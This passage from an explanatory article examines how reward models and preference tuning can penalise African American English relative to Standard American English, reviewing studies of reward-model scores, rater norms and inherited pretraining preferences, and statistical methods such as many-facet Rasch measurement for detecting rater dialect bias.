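Like NVIDIA's filtering of outlying labels, voting removes careless mistakes but also overrules the people who like AAE or don't mind it. A developer who trained on all five labels instead would keep the share at 60%. Voting also amplifies the preference only when raters disagree about the same pair. If they all agreed on every pair, choosing SAE in 60% of pairs and AAE in the rest, the share would stay at 60% after voting.

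### When almost no pair contains dialect

So far the raters have seen both forms, but in practice AAE is scarce in preference data. If no pair contains any AAE, f has the same value for both responses in each pair, and the form term cancels out of every prediction. A w of 5, 0 or -5 would then fit the data equally well, and the raters' views about AAE would have no direct effect.

A handful of pairs is not much better. If a dataset had four pairs comparing SAE with AAE and SAE won three, the best estimate of w would be ln(3), or 1.1. The 95% confidence interval would run from about -1.2 to 3.4, so raters might choose SAE anywhere from 24% to 97% of the time.

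The reward model has to extrapolate to score an AAE response, and the language model it started from influences how it does so. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on identical preference data with identical settings. They had each model score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma models to words about relationships, such as "friends". The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original language models.

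With about 77,000 preference pairs, the difference narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Bringing the Llama and Gemma models close together took roughly 100,000 pairs, which was still not enough for models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Christian and colleagues did not test dialect. But since tens of thousands of ordinary pairs left a difference over "love" and "freedom", they are unlikely to erase an association between AAE and laziness that a model picked up in pretraining.

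A reward model's choices depend partly on the random seed used to pretrain its starting model. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models that differed only in that seed and built reward models from them. The reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but when two with different starting models each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Good accuracy on a standard test set is therefore weak evidence of how a reward model will treat text unlike its training data, and AAE is such text for most reward models.

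The reward model may also penalize dialect features because they resemble errors. Ordinary preference data contain plenty of typos and dropped words, and raters have good reason to mark these down. Suppose a response with such an error loses 70% of the time to an otherwise equal one. The reward model would learn a penalty of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for the error. If it applies half that penalty to "the air so dry", the AAE answer about deserts loses 0.42, and the predicted probability that the SAE answer wins is 60%. Raters who favoured SAE 60% of the time would produce the same dialect penalty, but here it could arise even if the raters had never seen AAE.

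*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes the general problem that limited preference data cannot distinguish the true reward from wrong alternatives that fit the data equally well. A reward model need not extrapolate against AAE, however. A language model trained on a lot of AAE might represent a missing copula differently from a typo, and a reward model built from it could then penalise typos without penalising missing copulas.

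### Scores under different prompts

When looking for a dialect penalty in a reward model's scores, only scores for responses to the same prompt are comparable. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so adding 10 to every score under one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score under another would not change the differences within pairs, the predicted probabilities or the loss. In symbols, r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) fit the data equally well for any function c of the prompt x, where y is the response. The raters' choices therefore determine the rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

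Suppose the SAE answer about deserts scores 3.6 when the user asks in SAE and 1.5 when the user asks in AAE. The two prompts' constants could account for the whole difference, so it doesn't show that the reward model rates the answer as better suited to the first user. Now suppose the AAE answer scores 2.4 under the SAE prompt and 1.0 under the AAE prompt. The SAE answer then leads by 1.2 under the SAE prompt and by 0.5 under the AAE prompt. These gaps can be compared because each constant cancels within its own prompt, and they suggest that the model penalises AAE less when the user writes in AAE.

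The constant does not affect the ideal tuned policy either. It multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which Z(x) cancels. The constant can do harm if a developer compares scores across prompts, for example by keeping only the highest-scoring responses in a whole dataset for further training. If AAE prompts happened to have low constants, this filtering would discard good answers to them.

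The constant also causes trouble for developers who combine several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that taking the median or the lowest score is meaningless if each model has its own constant. They add a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair toward a sum of zero. This puts the models on a common scale, but it adds no information about whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. Reward models also differ in more than the constant. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that the scores of ten reward models trained on the same data still disagreed after the researchers allowed for constant offsets.

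### Tuning without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model but keeps the raters' lean. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the tuned policy around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β × ln(tuned probability of y / starting probability of y) + β × ln Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it also cancels within a pair. The remaining terms go into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training adjusts the policy's probabilities until they predict the raters' choices. If raters choose a form 52.4% of the time in matched pairs, the loss is lowest when β times the change in the form's log-odds is 0.096. With β at 0.1, the form's odds rise 2.6-fold, the same increase as with a reward model.

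DPO also leaves the form term undetermined if no pair contains AAE. The loss then does not directly control how likely the policy is to write AAE, and that probability may shift as a side effect of what the policy learns from other pairs. The bias can still be tested without a separate reward model. Mire and colleagues included DPO-tuned models among the 17 reward models they tested, and compared responses by how much more probable tuning had made each one.

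The spread of "underscore" in Llama 3.2 is a check on the arithmetic, because Meta tuned that model partly with DPO. The verb became about 29 times as common, which for a rare word is roughly a 29-fold rise in odds. If β was 0.1 and a single round of DPO caused the whole rise, raters would have had to choose responses with "underscore" about 58% of the time, other things being equal. Juzek and Ward's participants showed a weaker preference than that, even between abstracts that differed in several such words. A lower β or repeated rounds of tuning could explain the difference, but so could causes unrelated to raters' taste in words.

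## What tests of reward models show about dialect

Researchers can measure a reward model's dialect penalty by giving it the same response in SAE and in AAE and comparing the scores. Mire and colleagues did this with 17 reward models, and all of them scored the SAE version higher on average, even when the user had written in AAE. But a computer program had produced the AAE, with spellings such as "deh" for "the". When the researchers used text written by people instead, more of the models favoured AAE than favoured SAE.

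### Seventeen reward models

The items came from RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs for testing reward models. People chose the better response in some pairs, while in others a strong model's response was assumed to be better than a weak one's. Mire and colleagues removed items containing code, since translating programming keywords would break the program, which left 1,843 of 2,985. They then converted every prompt and response to AAE with two sets of ten rules. One set changes grammar, for example by dropping the copula, and the other changes spelling to reflect pronunciation.

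The first test measured how often reward models scored the better response above the worse one when the whole item was in African American English (AAE). All 17 models did worse in AAE, by 1 to 7 percentage points. The average drop was 4 points, or about 74 items, and the drop was statistically significant in 12 models.

This drop does not measure the dialect penalty. Both responses are in AAE, so a fixed penalty would lower both scores equally and leave their order unchanged. A reward model could lose accuracy without any penalty because it processes AAE less well and fails to detect what makes one response better.

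Measuring the penalty itself requires keeping the prompt the same while changing the response from SAE to AAE. Mire and colleagues report the average gap in reward scores as Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by a standard deviation. The d values ranged from 0.39 to 0.96 with an SAE prompt and from 0.34 to 0.85 with an AAE prompt, favouring the SAE response in both cases. If the standard deviation is that of the gaps themselves, and the gaps follow a bell curve, the SAE response would score higher between 63% and 80% of the time under an AAE prompt.

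None of the 17 reward models scored AAE responses above SAE responses when the prompt was in AAE, as a model that rewarded matching the user's dialect would have. SAE's lead was narrower under AAE prompts in 13 of the models, but the average lead fell only slightly, from 0.62 to 0.57.

The results for seven of the models show little relationship between the measures. A positive d means the model favoured SAE.

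| Reward model | Change in accuracy (points) | d, converted responses to AAE prompts | d, human-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | -7 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | -6 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | -5 | 0.45 | -0.49 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | -5 | 0.47 | -0.65 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | -4 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B | -4 | 0.72 | -0.26 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | -2 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

RM-Mistral had one of the largest preferences for SAE responses, but its loss of accuracy was not significant, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have judged it nearly free of dialect bias. BTRM-Qwen2 had one of the smallest preferences, though it lost as much accuracy as any model.

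Mire and colleagues also report larger effects on the converted text (d between 0.44 and 1.03) in a general comparison of SAE and AAE versions. These figures don't match those from either fixed-prompt test, so the prompt probably changed along with the response. If so, part of the gap could come from the prompts, because preference data determine a reward model's scores only up to a constant for each prompt. The fixed-prompt tests avoid this problem and show a gap in the same direction.

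We can't tell from these effect sizes how far tuning would push a policy toward SAE. That depends on the gap in units of reward, and d is that gap divided by a spread that differs from model to model.

Most of the models had probably seen very little AAE in training. Mire and colleagues sampled the public preference datasets behind 13 of them and ran a classifier that estimates how much a text resembles tweets from Black neighbourhoods. The average score was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.39 for AAE written by people. The classifier's scores seem to reflect the casual style of tweets as well as dialect, since it gave 0.19 to SAE versions of those same texts and only about 0.10 to the program's AAE responses. Still, if the datasets contain as little AAE as these figures suggest, few raters chose between the two varieties, and the models mostly extrapolate when they score AAE.

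### Dialect or bad spelling

Some of the converted text looks like bad typing. After conversion, an answer about switching off the lights begins, "Sure, it is a few waz to tun off the lights". Using "it is" for "there are" is a real AAE feature, as in "it ain't no clouds". But "waz" and "tun" are attempts to spell a pronunciation, and few AAE speakers would write them in an explanation. The rules also turn "ways to manage" into "wase to manned" and "euthanize" into "ufenize". A rater who knew AAE well would have good reason to mark down answers with these spellings.

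The rules had passed some checks with AAE speakers. Three speakers judged the grammar rules, and a majority found each rule's output acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. Linguistics students who speak AAE gave the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. They were judging social media posts, where such spellings fit better than in a chatbot's medical advice. Mire and colleagues applied both sets of rules together, so their results don't show how much of the preference for SAE comes from grammar and how much from spelling.

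Conversion can also damage only one of the two responses. One prompt asks for a partner's iPhone PIN. The better response is a polite refusal of several sentences, which the conversion rules filled with "deh" and missing verbs. The worse response, "1234", had nothing to convert. One reward model preferred the refusal in SAE and "1234" in AAE. Another prompt asks the assistant to divide 45 by 9. The correct response became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", and a reward model switched its preference to the wrong response, "22.5". In items like these, a penalty for odd spelling affects only the better response and lowers measured accuracy.

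A further assumption is that the better response is still better after conversion to AAE. Mire and colleagues looked at a limited number of items and found this plausible, but some of their examples raise doubts. "I cannot fulfill that request" became "I cannot fulfill no request", which in AAE means that the assistant can't fulfil any request. "What is identity theft?" became "What identity theft?", which a reader could take for a denial. AAE speakers would have to judge the converted pairs afresh to check whether the labels still hold.

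Reward models also lose accuracy when researchers change a text in ways that have nothing to do with dialect. *reWordBench* (2025) tested seven leading reward models on RewardBench items altered in ways meant to leave the right choice the same. Accuracy fell substantially, even with alterations that could easily occur in ordinary use. The model that was most accurate on the original items lost its lead under 18 of 28 kinds of alteration. Mire and colleagues did not test changes unrelated to dialect for comparison. Any unfamiliar rewording might therefore cause a drop of 4 points, whether or not it used AAE.

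Dialect grammar alone does seem to lower language models' scores somewhat, at least when they answer questions. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, used only grammar rules to convert multiple-choice questions into dialect and left the answers unchanged. With AAE grammar, three models lost 1.9 to 3.6 points on yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, and a point or less on science exam questions. Much of the loss came from a few features. Existential "it" (as in "it ain't no clouds"), the absent copula before a noun and "y'all" each accounted for at least 45% of the loss on the questions where they applied.

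The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 20%, is less informative. It counts only questions that a model answered correctly in SAE, so it includes every lucky guess that the model then got wrong in AAE. On a test of general knowledge, the small model Gemma-2B scored 34.1% in SAE and 34.2% in AAE, yet it lost 15.6 points by this measure.

Pan and colleagues also cite research in which AAE written by people lowered accuracy more than AAE produced by rules. Tests that use rule-based conversion may therefore understate how poorly models understand real AAE, even if they overstate how poorly models rate it. A dialect feature that makes a model misinterpret a question does not necessarily lower the score a model gives to a response.

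### Tweets without a prompt

To check their results on real AAE, Mire and colleagues combined two collections of human-written pairs. The larger, published by Groenwold and colleagues in 2020, pairs 2,019 tweets with SAE versions by crowd workers. The other pairs 346 online posts and pieces of transcribed speech with SAE versions by AAE speakers. On these 2,365 pairs, six reward models significantly favoured SAE, nine favoured AAE and two favoured neither. The strongest preference for SAE (d = 0.34) was smaller than the strongest preference for AAE (d = 0.65).

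These pairs avoid the misspellings, but they are unusual inputs for a reward model, which learns to score replies, because a tweet is not a reply to a prompt. Mire and colleagues left the prompt empty and entered the tweet as the assistant's response. They acknowledge that nobody knows how an empty prompt affects the scores. Both versions had the same prompt, so at least any constant it added to their scores cancels when the two are compared.

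Four of the five DPO-tuned models favoured AAE here, including the three with the strongest preferences for it. Their scoring method may partly explain this. A DPO-tuned model's score is the ratio of a text's probability after tuning to its probability before, so if the starting model assigns AAE a low probability, that affects both numbers and largely cancels out. The results therefore mean that tuning raised the probability of the AAE tweets relative to the SAE versions, but the tuned models could still be much less likely to write AAE. On the converted responses, all five favoured SAE.

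Mire and colleagues also correlated each model's scores with how strongly the classifier associated a text with AAE. On the human-written texts, nine models gave lower scores to more AAE-like texts and eight gave them higher scores. The strongest negative correlation was -0.32, which corresponds to about 10% of the variation in scores. These correlations compare tweets on different subjects, so a model that gives lower scores to swearing or gossip could produce such a correlation even if grammar didn't affect its scores.

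The converted items therefore have realistic prompts, but their AAE is doubtful. The tweets are real AAE without prompts. Mire and colleagues think the results differ partly because the tweets are so unlike ordinary preference data, and they call for AAE speakers to write pairs in the usual format. Until someone tests such pairs, it is safe to expect most reward models to score the answer about deserts lower if it says "deh air so dry", but less certain that they would do so if it says "the air so dry".

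### The same answer to two prompts

A later study seems to contradict Mire and colleagues. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten newer reward models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on reasoning problems that AAE speakers had rewritten from SAE. The dialect gaps were small and inconsistent. Five models gave significantly higher scores with SAE, three gave higher scores with AAE, and two showed no significant difference.

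The direction also depended on the task. Here the scores of all ten models are pooled, and a positive gap means a higher score with SAE:

| Task | Average gap in reward |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | -0.08 |
| Planning | -0.14 |

None of these gaps exceeded a d of 0.25, although the test statistics for individual models imply values up to about 0.4. Yang concludes that reward models' dialect bias is incoherent and too unstable to correct the bias that language models acquire earlier in training.

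But Yang changed the prompt and kept the response the same. Each reward model scored the correct answer to a problem written in SAE, then the same answer to the same problem written in AAE. The gap between the two scores includes the difference between the two prompts' constants. A reward model could therefore show a gap and still score the right answer above a wrong one by the same margin under both prompts. Tuning would then push the policy toward the right answer equally hard under both.

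Gaps that change sign from task to task are therefore unsurprising, and they provide little evidence about how a tuned model would treat AAE speakers. They also don't affect the main result of Mire and colleagues, because a reward model could score every AAE response much lower and still show no gap in Yang's test, which keeps the response the same. The test would have been more useful if it had also scored a wrong answer to each problem, because the difference between the right and wrong answers' scores can be compared across prompts.

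The same caution applies to a reversal that Yang reports between two reward models from the research institute Ai2. Both start from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The one trained from the base version gave scores that were 0.41 higher on average with SAE prompts, while the one trained from the instruction-tuned version gave scores that were 0.19 higher with AAE prompts. Yang takes this as a sign that instruction tuning reverses the bias, but nothing in the training of these two separate reward models would have made their prompt constants agree.

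Yang's other test of reward models does hold the prompt fixed. Yang used the method of Christian and colleagues, who had reward models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Yang collected tokens that occur only in AAE texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others that occur only in SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". In nine of the ten models, the AAE-only tokens scored higher on average, with a mean d of 0.24 across all ten.

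However, the tokens are not matched pairs. "Calculate" is a poor answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, regardless of how the reward model scores SAE. The test also misses most of what makes AAE distinctive. All the words in "Desert nights be cold" are ordinary SAE words, and an absent copula leaves no word to score. Yang concludes that a reward model's scores for isolated tokens do not predict its scores for whole texts, which seems right.

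### Dialect compared with typing errors

Yang compared dialect with typing errors, but in language models rather than reward models. The models answered the reasoning problems in SAE, in AAE, in translation and in copies of the SAE version damaged in various ways, such as by randomly deleting 15% of the characters. AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 points on average. The damaged and translated versions lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points.

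This is evidence against the idea that models do worse on AAE only because the text is unfamiliar. Most words with typing errors are still easy to recover, while AAE may express a relation between words in a way the model has not learned. Some of the people who rewrote the problems may also have made them slightly harder or more ambiguous, which random typing errors are less likely to do consistently.

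Yang got a different result when comparing what base models would learn from each text. Training on a text changes a model's internal numbers in a particular direction, called the gradient. Yang computed gradients in nine base models and measured the gradients' similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

| Compared with an SAE problem | Average similarity of gradients |
|---|---|
| A different SAE problem | 0.57 |
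| The same problem, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem, 5% of characters inserted | 0.47 |
| The same problem, 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |

By this measure, AAE resembles heavy damage to the text. Training on two unrelated SAE problems would change a model in more similar ways than training on an SAE problem and its own AAE version. Some of this similarity is expected, because the SAE problems share a formal style and much of their layout, and the gradient for predicting each next word depends on style. Still, the result suggests that what a base model learns from SAE carries over poorly to AAE, and reward models usually start from base models.

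None of this replaces a comparison that Mire and colleagues did not make, between AAE responses and responses with a few typing errors. A reward model that scored the AAE responses no lower would be treating dialect features as errors, while a much lower score would mean it was penalizing something more specific.

### Varieties of English before and after tuning

A dialect penalty affects users only if it carries over to the policy. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024), an early study, suggested that preference tuning does less to favour one variety of English than the earlier stage of tuning on example answers. It compared models at successive stages of training. The models read transcripts of a word game between American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English, in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. Each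 transcript stopped just before the correct guess, and the model had to supply the word.

Before tuning, models built on Llama 2 correctly guessed about 5% of the words and models built on Mistral about 8%, with little difference between varieties of English. Tuning on example answers improved results for every variety, but by different amounts. One Mistral model gained 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. The gap between varieties grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1. Preference tuning then changed the results little, though it significantly improved one model's score on American English.

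The small gap before tuning is weak evidence that the base models treated the varieties equally. A model that gets 5% of the words right can't score 17 points lower with Indian speakers. The base models may have failed to identify the task as guessing a word, and tuning may have revealed a difference that was already there.

The study also provides little evidence about human raters. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels for the models whose intermediate versions were public. People supplied them for Llama 2 Chat, but Meta had not released the version from before preference tuning, so Ryan and colleagues could not separate the effect of preference tuning from that of the stage before it. They also did not test AAE.

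Another of their experiments shows that a language model may not pick up a reward model's preference at all. They took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the Starling reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. They ranked the countries separately for each question, which removes any constant the reward model adds to every answer to that question. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll of US adults, the overall ranking closely matched American opinion, with a correlation of 0.926. Yet the language model tuned with this reward model did not share the ranking, and its preferences stayed close to those of the other models built on Mistral.

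Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these hardly came up during tuning, so the reward model had no chance to influence the answers. The same could happen with dialect. A reward model can directly lower the probability of AAE responses only if the policy writes some during tuning. If the prompts are almost all in SAE and the policy answers in SAE, even a large penalty may have little effect. The developer would then find a clear dialect penalty in the reward model but little sign of its effect in the policy, which might still avoid AAE for other reasons.

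Newer models still do worse when people write to them in AAE. In Yang's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with step-by-step reasoning solved 91.1% of the reasoning problems in SAE and 88.0% in AAE. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 55.9% to 50.2%. All eight models in this comparison scored lower on AAE overall.

### Steering a model toward AAE

Tuned models also tend to continue AAE in SAE. For all six open models in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (July 2026), the SAE continuation of a tweet was less surprising than the AAE one, even after an AAE beginning. When the researchers asked which continuation was better, most of the models again chose SAE. The wording of the question doesn't fully explain this, since Phi-4 still chose SAE after an AAE beginning 62.7% of the time when asked for the "most stylistically consistent" continuation.

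The multiple-choice results depend heavily on where the researchers cut each tweet in two. With a different cut, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation for an AAE beginning 60.1% of the time instead of 40.1%, and all six models chose it more than half the time. The researchers attribute this to models avoiding continuations from the other version of the tweet because these may repeat or omit a word where they meet the beginning.

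They therefore rely mainly on a combined score based on probabilities, which was stable across cuts. This score adds a model's lean toward SAE after SAE beginnings to its lean toward SAE after AAE beginnings, so a model that strongly preferred SAE after SAE and mildly preferred AAE after AAE would still get a positive score. The score shows that the models lean toward SAE overall, but it can't show that they do so when the user writes in AAE. The evidence for that is the models' surprise at each continuation.

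The lean toward SAE could also predate preference tuning. All nine of Yang's base models predicted AAE less well than SAE, with an average gap of about 0.56 in log probability per token. A typical AAE token therefore got about 57% of the probability of an SAE token before raters had any influence. The July study included no base models, so it doesn't show whether tuning made the lean stronger or weaker.

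The researchers used a method called activation steering to reduce the lean toward SAE without further training. They fed a model 7,000 pairs of tweet beginnings, in AAE and SAE, and recorded its internal activity at the last word of each. The average difference between the AAE and SAE recordings gives a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to AAE. To choose where to apply it, they scrambled the model's representation of the AAE features, restored the original activity one layer at a time, and picked the four layers that did most to bring back a preference for AAE. When the model runs, a small program adds the AAE direction to its activity at those layers.

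Steering raised the share of AAE continuations chosen after AAE by 18 to 24 points, to between 50% and 66%. The share of SAE continuations chosen after SAE changed by less than 3 points. Including four worked examples in the prompt raised the AAE share by only 5 to 10 points, and fine-tuning on matching continuations raised it by 6 to 12. These comparisons all use the same cuts, so the problem with the joins should affect them less. Scores on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic barely changed, though Phi-3 became noticeably worse at predicting SAE.

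Steering relies on patterns the model has already learned, so these models have evidently learned more AAE than they ordinarily use. A lack of AAE in the training data therefore can't be the only reason they continue in SAE. Something also makes SAE the default, and steering can override that default whether it came from raters, the example answers or the text from which the model first learned English.

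## How to tell raters' norms from other causes of dialect bias

If a reward model scores the AAE answer about deserts below the SAE one, its raters' norms may be the cause, but the penalty could also come from an AI judge, the language model the developer started with, a shortage of AAE in the preference data, or badly written AAE in the test. The cause matters because hiring different raters may do little about a penalty that existed before anyone labelled a pair.

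| Possible cause | What to expect if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Raters' norms | The penalty changes when different people label the same pairs |
| An AI judge's norms | The penalty changes with the judge, or when people replace it |
| The pretrained model | Reward models built from different language models differ, even with identical preference data |
| Too little AAE in the preference data | Other rare varieties do about as badly, and adding labelled AAE pairs moves the penalty toward the raters' actual preference |
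| Faulty conversion to AAE | The penalty disappears when AAE speakers write the test items |

Several causes of dialect bias can operate at once. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 19 language models labeled texts in AAE and SAE. All 19 rated the AAE texts less professional in tone, and 14 rated them less credible. Many gaps were small, and only 121 of 304 dialect comparisons were statistically significant. Still, a developer who trained a reward model on such labels could give it a dialect penalty without using human raters.

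The evidence that scarce data causes dialect bias is mixed. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that language models' bias against a dialect correlates with how badly they predict it, as unfamiliarity would lead one to expect. But the models associated AAE with words such as "shady" and "aggressive", and a postcolonial variety of Black English with a different set of stereotypes, which unfamiliarity alone would not explain. A useful control would be a style that is rare in preference data but carries no stigma, such as the prose of Victorian novels. If a reward model scored that style as low as AAE, there would be less reason to look for a norm about AAE in particular.

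Converted text can overstate or understate the effect of dialect. Mire and colleagues found a consistent penalty only in converted text, while research cited in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) found that rule-based AAE understates how much real AAE lowers models' accuracy. Using a language model to write the test items creates another problem, because reward models slightly favor text written by the model they were built from, according to *RewardBench 2* (2025). A reward model built from Llama might therefore prefer an SAE answer partly because Llama wrote it.

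### What a reward model inherits

Christian and colleagues provide the best evidence that a reward model has some of its preferences before it is trained on preference data. Among the reward models they trained, Llama models leaned toward achievement and Gemma models toward relationships. The same split appeared in ten leading public reward models, which scored words as answers to 54 prompts, half positive ("the greatest thing ever") and half negative ("the worst thing ever"). The pattern reversed with the negative prompts, so the models were not just giving certain words high scores whatever the question. The difference was medium-sized (d of 0.40 to 0.43).

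The underlying language models already differed in the same way, whatever their size. In all 21 comparisons between a Llama 3 model and a Gemma 2 model, the Llama model leaned more toward "freedom" and the Gemma model more toward "love". The gap tended to grow with the size of the models, so a developer can't count on a bigger base model to remove an inherited preference.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on two preference datasets, and the choice of dataset made little difference. When they varied the size of one dataset from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the Llama and Gemma models became similar only near the top of that range. Yet two public reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs still differed strikingly. The training method for those two models is designed to preserve more of the base model's language ability, and it may also preserve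 the base model's preferences.

This design would need a change before it could explain a dialect penalty, because it detects only differences between base models. If Llama and Gemma both associated AAE with carelessness, reward models built from them would share the penalty, and the comparison would not reveal its source. This is a real possibility, since all nine base models that Yang tested predicted AAE less well than SAE. To isolate the raters' effect, researchers have to keep the base model fixed and change the labels.

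### Hidden pairs in ordinary work

Before training anything, a developer could find out what the raters do. Johnson and VanBrackle slipped altered essays into the Georgia exam's normal queue, and a developer could slip matched pairs into a rating queue in the same way. Each hidden pair would set the SAE answer about deserts against one of these:

| Version | How it might begin |
|---|---|
| AAE | "Desert nights be cold because the air so dry" |
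| Typing errors | "Desert nights are usualy cold because teh air is so dry" |
| Second-language errors | "Desert nights are usually cold because air is so dry" |
| Identical SAE text | "Desert nights are usually cold because the air is so dry" |

If raters preferred the SAE answer to the AAE and mistyped versions equally often, they might be treating AAE as carelessness. If they preferred it to the AAE version 70% of the time but to the second-language version only 55% of the time, they would be reacting to something more specific, as the Georgia graders seem to have done. The Georgia experiment did not settle whether its AAE errors were simply more serious than the others. A developer could reduce that doubt by checking that separate readers understand each version equally well and quickly.

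A pair of identical responses is meant to catch raters who always click on the left. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes such catch items, as well as pairs repeated later with the responses in reverse order.

Raters may notice the test, though, because two answers that say the same thing, one of them in AAE, would look odd in a queue with almost no other AAE. A rater who guessed the purpose might hide a dislike of AAE. A less conspicuous method is to start with two answers that differ in content and choose at random which one, if either, appears in AAE, so that no rater has to see the same content twice. Suppose answer A beats answer B 60% of the time when both are in SAE, 45% of the time when only A is in AAE, and 73% of the time when only B is. The log-odds of choosing A are then about 0.4, -0.2 and 1.0, so AAE lowers either answer's log-odds of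 being chosen by about 0.6.

### A severity term for each rater

A pool's average can conceal large differences between raters. To estimate them, give each rater j a dialect severity, d_j:

log-odds that rater j chooses A over B = c + d_j × (s_A - s_B)

Here c is how much better A's content is, and s is 1 for a response in SAE and 0 for one in AAE. In a matched pair c is zero, so a rater with a severity of 0.4 chooses the SAE response 60% of the time, and one with a severity of 1.5 chooses it 82% of the time. If the AAE response's content is better by 1, the milder rater chooses that response 65% of the time, but the harsher rater chooses it only 38%.

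Language testers have long used a similar method, called many-facet Rasch measurement after the statistician Georg Rasch. A facet is anything that systematically affects a score, such as the examinee, the scoring criterion or the person doing the scoring. Thomas Eckes gives the basic formula in the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009):

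ln(probability of score k / probability of score k-1) = θ - β - α - τ

θ is the examinee's proficiency, β is the criterion's difficulty, α is the grader's severity, and τ is the difficulty of moving from one score to the next. A computer program estimates all of these together, so it can correct the score of someone who happened to get two harsh graders.

Eckes applied the formula to essays by 307 learners of German. Two of the graders gave the same mark to only 24% of the 21 essays they shared, but most of their disagreement was a difference in severity rather than unreliability. One of them never gave a lower mark than the other, and they ranked the essays similarly (a correlation of 0.66).

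High agreement can be just as misleading, because graders who share a bias also agree. Eckes adds that graders may agree because they attend to superficial features. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people who judged the similarity of pairs of responses agreed much more about form than about meaning (0.61 against 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). A developer who selects preference raters for agreement might therefore end up with those who pay most attention to form.

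A dialect norm makes a rater's severity depend on what is being judged, whereas general harshness applies to every response and cancels out when the rater compares two. *Rater effects*, an editorial on testing research, defines differential rater functioning as a fluctuation between harsh and lenient ratings that depends on an identifiable aspect of the situation, such as the examinee's subgroup. To test for it, researchers add two terms to the rating formula, one for the group and one for each combination of rater and group. When Eckes tested for gender this way, women scored 0.66 higher than men on the log-odds scale, and no individual rater departed significantly from that pattern.

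That analysis can't show by itself whether the 0.66 is fair. If every grader had favoured women to the same degree, the program would have recorded the favouritism as proficiency. To judge fairness, Eckes had to rely on earlier research suggesting that women write slightly better on average. The same problem would arise with ordinary AAE essays or responses, because a penalty that everyone applies looks like poor quality. Matched pairs avoid this problem because their content is the same by construction, so the average of d_j measures the whole pool's norm as well as the differences within it.

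*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) applied the method to AI training data, giving each person who labelled hate speech a severity term. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) extended this to nine language models labelling comments aimed at 14 identity groups. Of the 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant shift in severity. All nine models, for instance, rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than expected. But Sachdeva and Boudol fixed each comment's hatefulness at the value estimated from human labels, so a bias that people and models share would not appear in these results.

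To compare raters, a developer must also give them some of the same items. If one group judges only medical answers and another only recipes, the developer can't tell whether a difference in ratings comes from the raters or the answers. Including the same hidden pairs in everyone's work would make the groups comparable. A rater's severity can also change over a long shift, and *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticizes common versions of the method for assuming that severity doesn't depend on the order in which people rate.

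### How many ratings it takes

Small preferences need a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing Juzek and Ward's 52.4% from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.524 × 0.476)) / 0.024)² ≈ 3,400

independent ratings. The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success, and 0.024 is the gap between the two percentages.

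Twenty ratings from one person are not independent, because that person's taste affects them all. If each rater supplies m ratings and the correlation between two ratings by the same rater is ρ, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of 1 + (m-1)ρ. Even a correlation of 0.05 means that raters' personal rates of choosing SAE have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

| Ratings per rater | Ratings needed, ρ = 0.05 | Raters needed |
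|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,400 | 3,400 |
| 20 | about 6,600 | about 330 |
| 100 | about 20,200 | about 200 |
| 1,000 | about 173,000 | about 170 |

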